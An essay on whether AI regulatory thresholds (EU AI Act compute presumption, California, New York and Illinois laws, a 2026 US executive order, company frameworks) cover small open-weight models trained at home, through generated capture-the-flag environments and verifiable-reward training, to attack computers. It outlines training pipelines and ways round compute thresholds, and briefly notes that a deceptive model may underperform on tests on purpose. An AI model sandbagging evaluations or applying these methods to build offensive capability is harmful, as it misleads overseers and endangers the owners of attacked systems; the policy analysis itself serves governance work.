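# Can AI capability thresholds hold when generated training environments teach small models dangerous skills?

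## What a threshold measures and what it means for one to hold

In AI regulation, a threshold is a measurable line past which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other thresholds depend on what a model can do in tests or on who may use it. Thresholds based on computing power rest on the assumption that the most dangerous models take the most computation to train, while limits on who may use the strongest models rest on the assumption that a few companies will keep control of them.

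Both assumptions are weaker for small downloadable models. Such a model can practise attacks on computer systems inside generated environments, which are sandboxed tasks that software builds and marks. If the practice gives it a dangerous skill, the model may still be far below the threshold that regulators set to identify dangerous models, and no company controls who runs it.

### Why regulators want a line in advance

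Much law relies on courts to assign blame after someone has suffered a loss. That approach suits AI badly where the harm is severe or irreversible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and developers should set limits that prevent such harm (*ex ante*) rather than add safeguards after it happens (*ex post*). It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety because risk estimates are so rough.

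If policymakers regulate before the evidence is strong, the rules may be useless, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A threshold that someone can check in advance eases the dilemma somewhat, because crossing it can trigger a fairly light duty, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

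### Three kinds of line

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard reasons for choosing this quantity. Training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure and a great deal of power, governments can deny people access to advanced chips through export controls and licences, and operations are easy to quantify. Ansari also notes a weakness in the European, American and British schemes, which all rely on developers' self-reported figures with no independent technical check.

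A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, whatever its size. Capability indicates danger more directly than size does, but it is much harder to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the difficulties. A model may have a skill that testers fail to draw out. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Developers can choose tests likely to give favorable results, and a developer or a deceptive model can make the model underperform on purpose. The tests also can't be run until there is a model to test.

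An access restriction limits who may use a model that its developer hosts. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can screen content with classifiers and enforce an acceptable-use policy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both measures. These controls depend on the developer keeping the model's parameters private. A licence is a weak substitute for them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's downloadable models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

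Some writers would prefer to define a threshold directly by risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Raman and colleagues observe that risk estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range and give no clear threshold.

### How to count training compute

For most language models the count comes from a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models, explains the 6. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about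 twice as many operations, or 4. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, called "experts", so its P should include only the parameters active for that token.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

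6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week at full speed, so a single chip would still need more than seven years to reach that total.

By this formula, a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. If only 3 billion of the parameters were active, it would need 560 trillion. The largest training set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens. Ordinary training will therefore rarely take a model of this size over the threshold, whatever the model learns.

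If a developer does not publish P and D, an analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. No capability test is nearly that precise, which is a large part of compute's appeal as a threshold measure.

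### The case for compute thresholds, and its limits

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest early case for these thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm.

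They also list several practical advantages of training compute. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so precautions such as protection against theft can be in place during the run. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It also tracks cost. On their assumptions about chip prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

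For small models, the most important merit of a compute threshold is that training compute is hard to reduce without losing capability. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. But the argument goes that if a developer cuts training compute while keeping the same architecture and training method, the model will be weaker and therefore less of a worry.

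Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose. They would use compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks.

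If capability tests come after a compute filter, a model below the compute line never reaches them. The paper accepts that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and leaves these partly to other kinds of regulation.

In the same paper, Heim and Koessler also concede that better architectures and training methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models over time. They class this as natural progress, distinct from deliberate evasion, and expect it to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They admit that the remedy is unclear. Lowering the threshold would keep it at the same capability but extend it to start-ups and academics, while raising it would keep the burden down but let more capable models through.

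Their recommendation to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first large run on general data, looks more open to challenge today. Their reasons were sensible: scaling laws describe pre-training, later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and measuring every fine-tuned version of a model would be unworkable. They knew that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but judged them unlikely to make a model more capable than others with orders of magnitude more pre-training.

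That judgement concerns general ability, and the paper expresses far less confidence about specialised models. It reports that AI tools for narrow biological tasks generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend much more on data quality, and it questions whether a compute threshold suits them. A small model trained in one offensive skill may be more like those tools than like a general assistant. If so, the 2024 case does not really cover it.

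### Open weights, post-training and size

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall such a model after release. Copies spread freely, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further.

That further training is a form of post-training, which is everything done to a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and post-training as needing only moderate compute. It also finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra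 computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

Open weights and post-training together change who can develop a given capability. Someone who downloads a model pays only for the work they do after pre-training, because the developer has already paid for the pre-training, which is seven chip-years in the Commission's example.

Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, were about 400 times larger than others. They argue against assessing such different models as one group. A small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) sets the limit at 30 billion parameters, a size that increasingly fits on cheap hardware thanks to quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model of that size takes up 60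 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 15 at 4 bits, which a high-end gaming card can hold. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and need servers with several data-centre chips.

Models that can run on one gaming card lag further behind the best models than the strongest open-weight models do. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. That estimate describes the strongest open-weight models, which may be too large for a gaming card.

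Training a large open-weight model may take enough compute to cross a threshold, in which case a regulator can require tests before release. Anyone who uses the model afterwards must buy or rent powerful hardware, and a cloud company may notice. A small model's original training run probably falls below the threshold, and its user needs only a good desktop computer. Mixture-of-experts models blur this distinction a little, because all their parameters take up memory but only the active ones add to training compute. Such a model can therefore be hard to run even if its training compute is relatively low.

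### Four tests

Whether a threshold "holds" is too vague a question to settle with evidence, but it can be split into four questions that evidence can address. These apply separately to each kind of threshold, and a threshold may hold for large open-weight models but fail for small ones. It may also do part of a job well. *Beyond Training* (2026), for instance, defends compute thresholds as a pre-screen at the training stage but says they don't govern anything that happens later.

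1. The line catches the dangerous models. For a compute threshold, this turns on whether a dangerous skill needs a great deal of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the point of failure: if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

2. It spares most harmless models. A threshold of zero would catch everything and be useless. Puri compared the compute behind simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with that behind ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and detecting spam. Every ordinary task needed more than any of the campaigns, so compute limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would hit business and research first. Even a high line takes in more models as time passes. Epoch AI extrapolates from about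 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

3. Evading it is costly. Someone who stays under the line should have to give up capability, money or time. Ansari names three possible ways round a compute threshold: training a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), fine-tuning an existing model, and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Intent hardly matters here. A person who adapts a downloaded model may slip under the line without ever having heard of it.

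4. It buys useful time. A line that will fail eventually can still be worth having if it delays the spread of a skill while defenders prepare. How long a delay has to be depends on the defenders: six months is plenty for an organisation that repairs its software within weeks, and close to worthless for one that takes years.

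## Which models the rules in force cover

In the European Union and the United States, the binding rules written for the most capable general-purpose models start from training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois each set theirs at 10^26. The only government scheme that starts from tested hacking ability is a voluntary US federal programme. In practice, someone who trains a small model at home falls outside all of these, for reasons that differ from rule to rule. Some of the gaps would be easier to close than others.

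### The European presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks the model poses across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The developer can use the notification to argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

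Open-weight models get no exemption here. The Act spares free and open-source models some paperwork, but only if they pose no systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It intends to try "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first. A recall can take a model out of use if it runs only on its developer's servers, but it does little about copies people have already downloaded.

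For small models, the definition behind the number matters more than the number, because it compares a model with the best models of the day and does not set a fixed level of danger. A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital after a better model comes out, but it is further behind "the most advanced". The European Commission describes its power to update the threshold in the same relative terms, as a way to keep identifying the most advanced models as the state of the art moves. It can change the figure or add further thresholds by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers that the AI Act gives it.

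Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, called the threshold "outdated" and complained that the Commission's simplification proposal left it unchanged (Euronews, 2025). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. These complaints are reasonable if the purpose is to pick out a handful of leading models, but raising the threshold would move it even further from small ones.

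### Designation without a compute figure

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria it lists include results of capability tests, number of users, scalability and access to tools. This power is the nearest thing in the Act to a capability threshold, and in principle it could apply to a model of any size.

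To be covered, a small model trained to attack computers would still need capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model that is excellent at one thing and mediocre at the rest fits that description poorly. The Commission might argue that impact alone is enough, for instance if thousands of people were using the model in attacks, but the harm would have started by then.

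The model must also be general-purpose. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's worked example took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, just below that threshold. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks, and one above it can fail to qualify if it is too narrow. Intensive training in a single skill might therefore help a developer argue that the rules do not cover its model.

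### The one-third rule for modified models

Most people who want a small model with a particular skill will start from someone else's. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has significantly changed. According to the same commentary, the Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third, and the rule is hard to apply when nobody outside the original developer knows the original total.

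The rule is stricter for small models in absolute terms, because the threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example, the threshold is about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one A100 chip about two and a half years at full speed. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest training set in the Commission's examples, would have taken about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One A100 would need more than 200 years to add a third of that. Someone who set out to do it could finish much faster with a rented cluster.

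Someone who does cross the line becomes a provider, but the European Commission limits their duties to the modification itself, meaning the changes made and the new training data. A provider who releases the model under a genuinely free licence may also be exempt from the technical documentation. If the model is small and no one has classed it as a systemic risk, the remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, neither of which addresses whether the model can break into computers.

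These duties also apply only to someone who places the model on the EU market. Placing it on the market includes offering it for download or through an online service, and certain internal uses, such as those essential to a service for other people. A person who trains a model and keeps it on a home computer has probably not done so.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

As of December 2026, all three European rules appear unchanged from a year earlier. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute presumption, the designation power and the duties of model providers. In that chapter it changed only the procedure for assessing codes of practice. The one-third rule is probably the easiest of the three to change. It is in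 guidelines that do not bind the courts, rather than in the Act, so the Commission could tighten it without new legislation.

The same regulation includes a ban that applies regardless of model size or training compute. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Regulators are to consider the provider's release strategy, including open-source release, when they judge which corrective measures are reasonable. The AI Act has no equivalent for models trained to attack computers. One would be harder to write, because security professionals have lawful uses for the same skill, while few people have a lawful use for the images.

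### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are closely related, but only California's is in force in December 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both became law in late 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the trade publication The Paypers gives the same date for New York's in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

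All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The laws reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these definitions "materially identical", but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an additional condition for New York, that the compute must have cost more than $100 million. New York's legislators amended their law after passing it, so Skadden may be describing the earlier version. If the condition survives, it would exempt only runs near the compute threshold, because 10^26 operations cost about $70 million on Heim and Koessler's price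 assumptions.

The rules cover few models so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at "only a handful". The firm also notes that the laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in these states can use their models, so on paper a Chinese laboratory that publishes a large enough model has the same duties as a Californian one.

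The state laws treat modification very differently from EU law. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, but the states also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage counts the original training run plus whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under these rules, a company that stops pre-training just short of 10^26 operations must still count any reinforcement learning it does afterwards.

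Adding the two together still leaves a small model below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 30-billion-parameter model above used 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in its original training, and would need more than fourteen times that amount in additional training to reach the threshold.

The wording is less clear about someone who downloads a very large open-weight model and trains it a little further. The modified model's total compute is above 10^26 because the original training run counts. But the text defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" at that level, and the downloader used only a tiny fraction of it. A court could read this either way. The Illinois text includes individuals in its definition of a "person", so private people aren't automatically excluded. Under the broader reading, a hobbyist who shared a modified copy would have to publish a transparency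 report, but wouldn't have enough revenue to trigger the heavier duties.

Under these rules, all frontier developers must publish basic information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents, which Illinois requires within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, gives the Illinois penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

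The Illinois text counts hacking as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the model carries out the cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. An attack by a criminal who closely directs the model would not obviously qualify, however large the damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model. For smaller models, the Illinois General Assembly only encourages developers to report incidents.

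### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Unlike the state laws, the order contains no compute figure. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

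Of the triggers in the government rules described here, this one best fits the problem of small models. It depends on what a model can do to a computer system. The definition does not include the model's size or training history, so a small model that scored high enough would qualify. The order does not mention modification, but a capability test hardly needs a separate rule for it, since a modified model can be tested again.

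Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't tune a model to its questions, which removes one of the weaknesses of capability tests that Heim and Koessler list. But outsiders can't judge whether the level is sensible, and a developer that doesn't talk to the government may not know whether its model reaches it.

The order requires very little of developers whose models qualify. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives objected that the wait would slow product releases. The final order cannot, by its own terms, be read as creating mandatory licensing or preclearance.

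Open-weight models may not even get the voluntary review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework implementing the order would not apply to them, citing three anonymous sources who had seen or heard of the policy. The order contains no such exemption, so any exemption would have to come from the framework.

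If the report is right, the exemption leaves out the models for which a review before release is most useful, because their developers can't recall them afterwards. In favor of the exemption, Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, and that many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. A voluntary scheme that asked them to do so might get no participants and still discourage small American developers. But the argument about capability weakens quickly. If open models lag by four months, which is Epoch AI's average estimate, one would reach a newly dangerous skill level within the year.

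The agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published it. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title, despite the order's wording. If large developers feel unable to refuse, the review may be less voluntary for them than it looks, but that pressure would not affect people who have no contact with the government.

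One part of the order does apply to those people, because it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally. This covers a person with a small model as much as a large criminal group, but only after an attack. The order does not make it an offence to train the model.

### Company frameworks

The large developers also set their own capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two for cybersecurity. A model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development too.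 OpenAI planned to test for these levels with automated evaluations, followed by deeper investigations such as having experts try to draw out the model's full abilities.

These definitions describe the danger much better than a FLOP count does, but they leave a lot to judgement, such as what counts as a reasonably well-defended target. The company that wants to release the model makes that judgement, and it also wrote the threshold. The 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

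From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses outside testers. Auditors will check whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether its thresholds were in the right place, because the Illinois text sets no minimum. A developer with careless thresholds could therefore comply in full.

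The EU's Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, works in a similar way through "Safety and Security Frameworks". According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must divide responsibility for risk into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), and their management must ensure that the people in those roles have enough staff, money and computing power. These requirements make sense for a company with hundreds of employees, but not for one person with a graphics card.

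A framework binds only the company that adopted it. This is enough to be useful for a closed model, because the company also controls how people use the model. For an open-weight model, the company can apply its threshold only until release. Testing the unmodified model before then may still underestimate the danger, because someone may later train it in the skill the testers were looking for. A careful developer would have to do that training itself before release and test the result. Nobody does this for the many modified versions that appear afterwards.

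These legal capability thresholds also apply only after a model has exceeded a compute threshold or, in Europe, after the Commission has designated it as posing systemic risk. The state laws require frameworks only for models above 10^26 operations, and the European Code's safety commitments apply to models with systemic risk.

The table applies each rule to the three cases. The last column assumes that the individual starts from a downloaded model.

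| Rule | (a) Large closed model | (b) Large open-weight model | (c) Individual who trains a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| EU designation | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Unlikely: the model must be general-purpose, on the EU market and equivalent to the most advanced models |
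| EU one-third rule | Applies to anyone who modifies the model that much | Applies to anyone who modifies the model that much | Only if the added training exceeds a third of the original and the model goes on the EU market |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (from January 2027), Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Same test; unclear for people who modify the model later | No |
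| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Yes, if it meets the classified benchmark, but voluntary | Reportedly exempt | In principle, if it meets the benchmark, but voluntary and reportedly exempt if the weights are open |
| Company frameworks | Yes, for the company's own models | Until release | No |
| Federal criminal law on hacking | Only if someone uses it in an attack | Only if someone uses it in an attack | Yes, once the individual attacks a system |

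## How a generated environment teaches an offensive skill

Almost no current rules cover a person who trains a small model at home. To teach that model to attack computers, the person needs tasks for it to practise on and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded. Software can now generate both in large numbers, though usually from existing material made by people.

### The training loop

Most of the practice tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which security students and professionals have long solved in competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a program or website. Submitting the right flag counts as proof that the player exploited the flaw, so nobody has to watch them do it.

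A generator produces many such tasks and varies details like passwords and file names so that the model can't memorise one answer. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that software can reset after every attempt. A program called the harness passes the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the results. The attempt ends when the model succeeds or runs out of turns, and a verifier checks the outcome. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new tasks.

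The same loop applies outside security. *ReSyn* (2026) describes it for general reasoning problems, where the model tries each question several times and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. In both cases, nobody has to explain the solution to the model, and the person running the loop may not know it.

### Imitation first, then trial and error

The simpler way to use marked attempts is supervised fine-tuning. A trainer collects trajectories (full records of attempts), discards the failures, and trains a student model to reproduce the successes step by step. The trajectories usually come from a stronger teacher model, so this is a kind of distillation. The student doesn't need to solve any of the tasks beforehand. But it sees only the situations the teacher got into, so it has no example to follow after a mistake the teacher never made. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann,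 Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for adding a second stage.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means a program can check the result without human ratings. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely, so the model gets practice recovering from its own errors.

This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Common versions of the method compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. If it gets ten attempts at each task and succeeds one time in ten, about 65 per cent of the tasks will produce at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, only about 1 per cent will, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Tasks that the model always solves don't help either, because there is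 again no difference between attempts to learn from. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese electronics company's latest models, describes filtering out tasks that the model always fails or always solves during training.

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) ran into this problem in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. Their model almost never found a flag on hard tasks, and instead learned to collect the partial credit they gave for well-formed answers. They therefore trained it only on easy tasks, and its success rate during training rose gradually from 10 to 30 per cent.

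Fine-tuning first raises the model's success rate, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. Xiaomi reports that a small model with 9 billion parameters originally scored 5.7 per cent on an internal test of reproducing known software flaws. It scored 31.3 per cent after fine-tuning on data from the larger MiMo models, and 47.0 per cent after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore contributed more than reinforcement learning. The test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, so the results show that the model learned this kind of exercise but give little evidence about whether the skill transfers to other kinds.

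### Four sources of practice tasks

Muzsai and colleagues built their Random-Crypto dataset by writing template-based generators for 50 types of cryptographic puzzle, which they used to produce 5,000 training tasks. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the easy ones. Training raised the share of unseen tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries from 35 to 88 per cent. This result appears to cover only easy tasks, because the same model solved 10 per cent of the full test set before training.

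A template can produce endless tasks, but they are all variations on what its author already knew. *unix-ctf* (2026), which also uses templates, checks whether a model has learned more than the templates by keeping 15 families of techniques out of training and testing the model only on those.

Old competition challenges offer more variety, because different people designed them for different contests. Setting one up again by hand can take an expert up to an hour. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, using a language model to write the files needed to run 658 challenges from a public archive developed by Arizona State University. This took half a second per challenge on average. About 98 per cent of the rebuilt challenges passed automatic checks in all three runs of the process.

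Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the 658 challenges repeatedly and solved 274. The team kept at most two trajectories per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left 486 trajectories. These were the entire training set, and the only training method was supervised fine-tuning.

Zhuo and colleagues tested their models on 323 challenges from three benchmarks: InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 22.0 per cent (about 71 challenges) in a single try to 31.9 per cent (about 103), a gain of 9.9 points. Half of the additional challenges it solved were at high-school level, and at professional level it still solved only 7 of 40. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with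 CTF-Dojo* reports gains of up to 11.6 points, with the same final score of 31.9 per cent.

The trained model finished slightly ahead of both its teachers, which scored 30.3 and 24.5 per cent on the same tests. This was possible because it learned only from the teachers' successes, some of which they achieved with hints. The team found published write-ups in which contestants explained how they had solved 150 of its challenges, removed the flags and gave the write-ups to the teachers. In a separate comparison of six models, such hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217.

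*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by the same team, used write-ups instead of a running system, so no program ran and no flaw was exploited. DeepSeek-V3 played both the contestant and the computer. As the contestant, it was given only the description of the challenge. As the computer, it had the write-up and the flag, made up plausible responses to the contestant's commands, and gave small hints when the contestant was stuck. An attempt counted as a success if the contestant arrived at the flag in the write-up and the record of the attempt passed some further checks.

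The team made 9,464 trajectories from 6,188 write-ups. After training on them, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same three benchmarks rose 11.4 points, from 22.0 to 33.4 per cent. The conference version (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 13.1 points.

CTF-Dojo came close to this result with about a twentieth as many trajectories, so an attempt on a real system seems to be much more useful for training than an imagined one. The advantage is less clear for smaller models. With 8 billion parameters, the Cyber-Zero model scored 23.2 per cent and the CTF-Dojo model 18.9. The Cyber-Zero model also scored slightly higher than a 32-billion-parameter model without this training, which reached 22.0 per cent. On these tests, a few thousand imagined trajectories made up for a fourfold difference in size. A compute threshold would almost certainly rank the larger model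 higher.

Xiaomi trained its model on real software flaws rather than competition puzzles designed to be solvable. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically tests open-source software and has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The model receives the flawed software and a description of one bug, and must produce an input that triggers it. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so the verifier uses fixed rules to compare the crash with the original bug report and check that the model triggered the right bug.

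Only 4 per cent of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning were about security. Even so, the largest model scored 94.0 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known flaws, up from 40.0 for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit and not just a crash, the score rose from 0.2 to 17.8 per cent, compared with 30.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Much else changed between the two versions, so the gains can't all be attributed to the security tasks. But the model is strongest at reproducing flaws, which the verifier checked during training, and much weaker at turning them into working exploits.

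These models have 310 billion and about a trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Xiaomi also released the 9-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 security tasks with their verifiers, and the training software, and these may matter more to someone working at home.

### What the generators need from outside

"Generated" rarely means made from nothing. All four methods reuse work that people did for other reasons, and most also need a capable model.

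| Source of tasks | What people supplied | What other models supplied | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (Random-Crypto) | Knowledge of each weakness, and a manual check of every puzzle type | A short story around each puzzle | The flag |
| Rebuilt competition challenges (CTF-Dojo) | 658 challenges, and write-ups for 150 of them | The files to run each challenge, and the trajectories | The flag, in a running system |
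| Simulated trajectories (Cyber-Zero) | 6,188 write-ups | Both the attempts and the computer's responses | The flag in the write-up, with nothing running |
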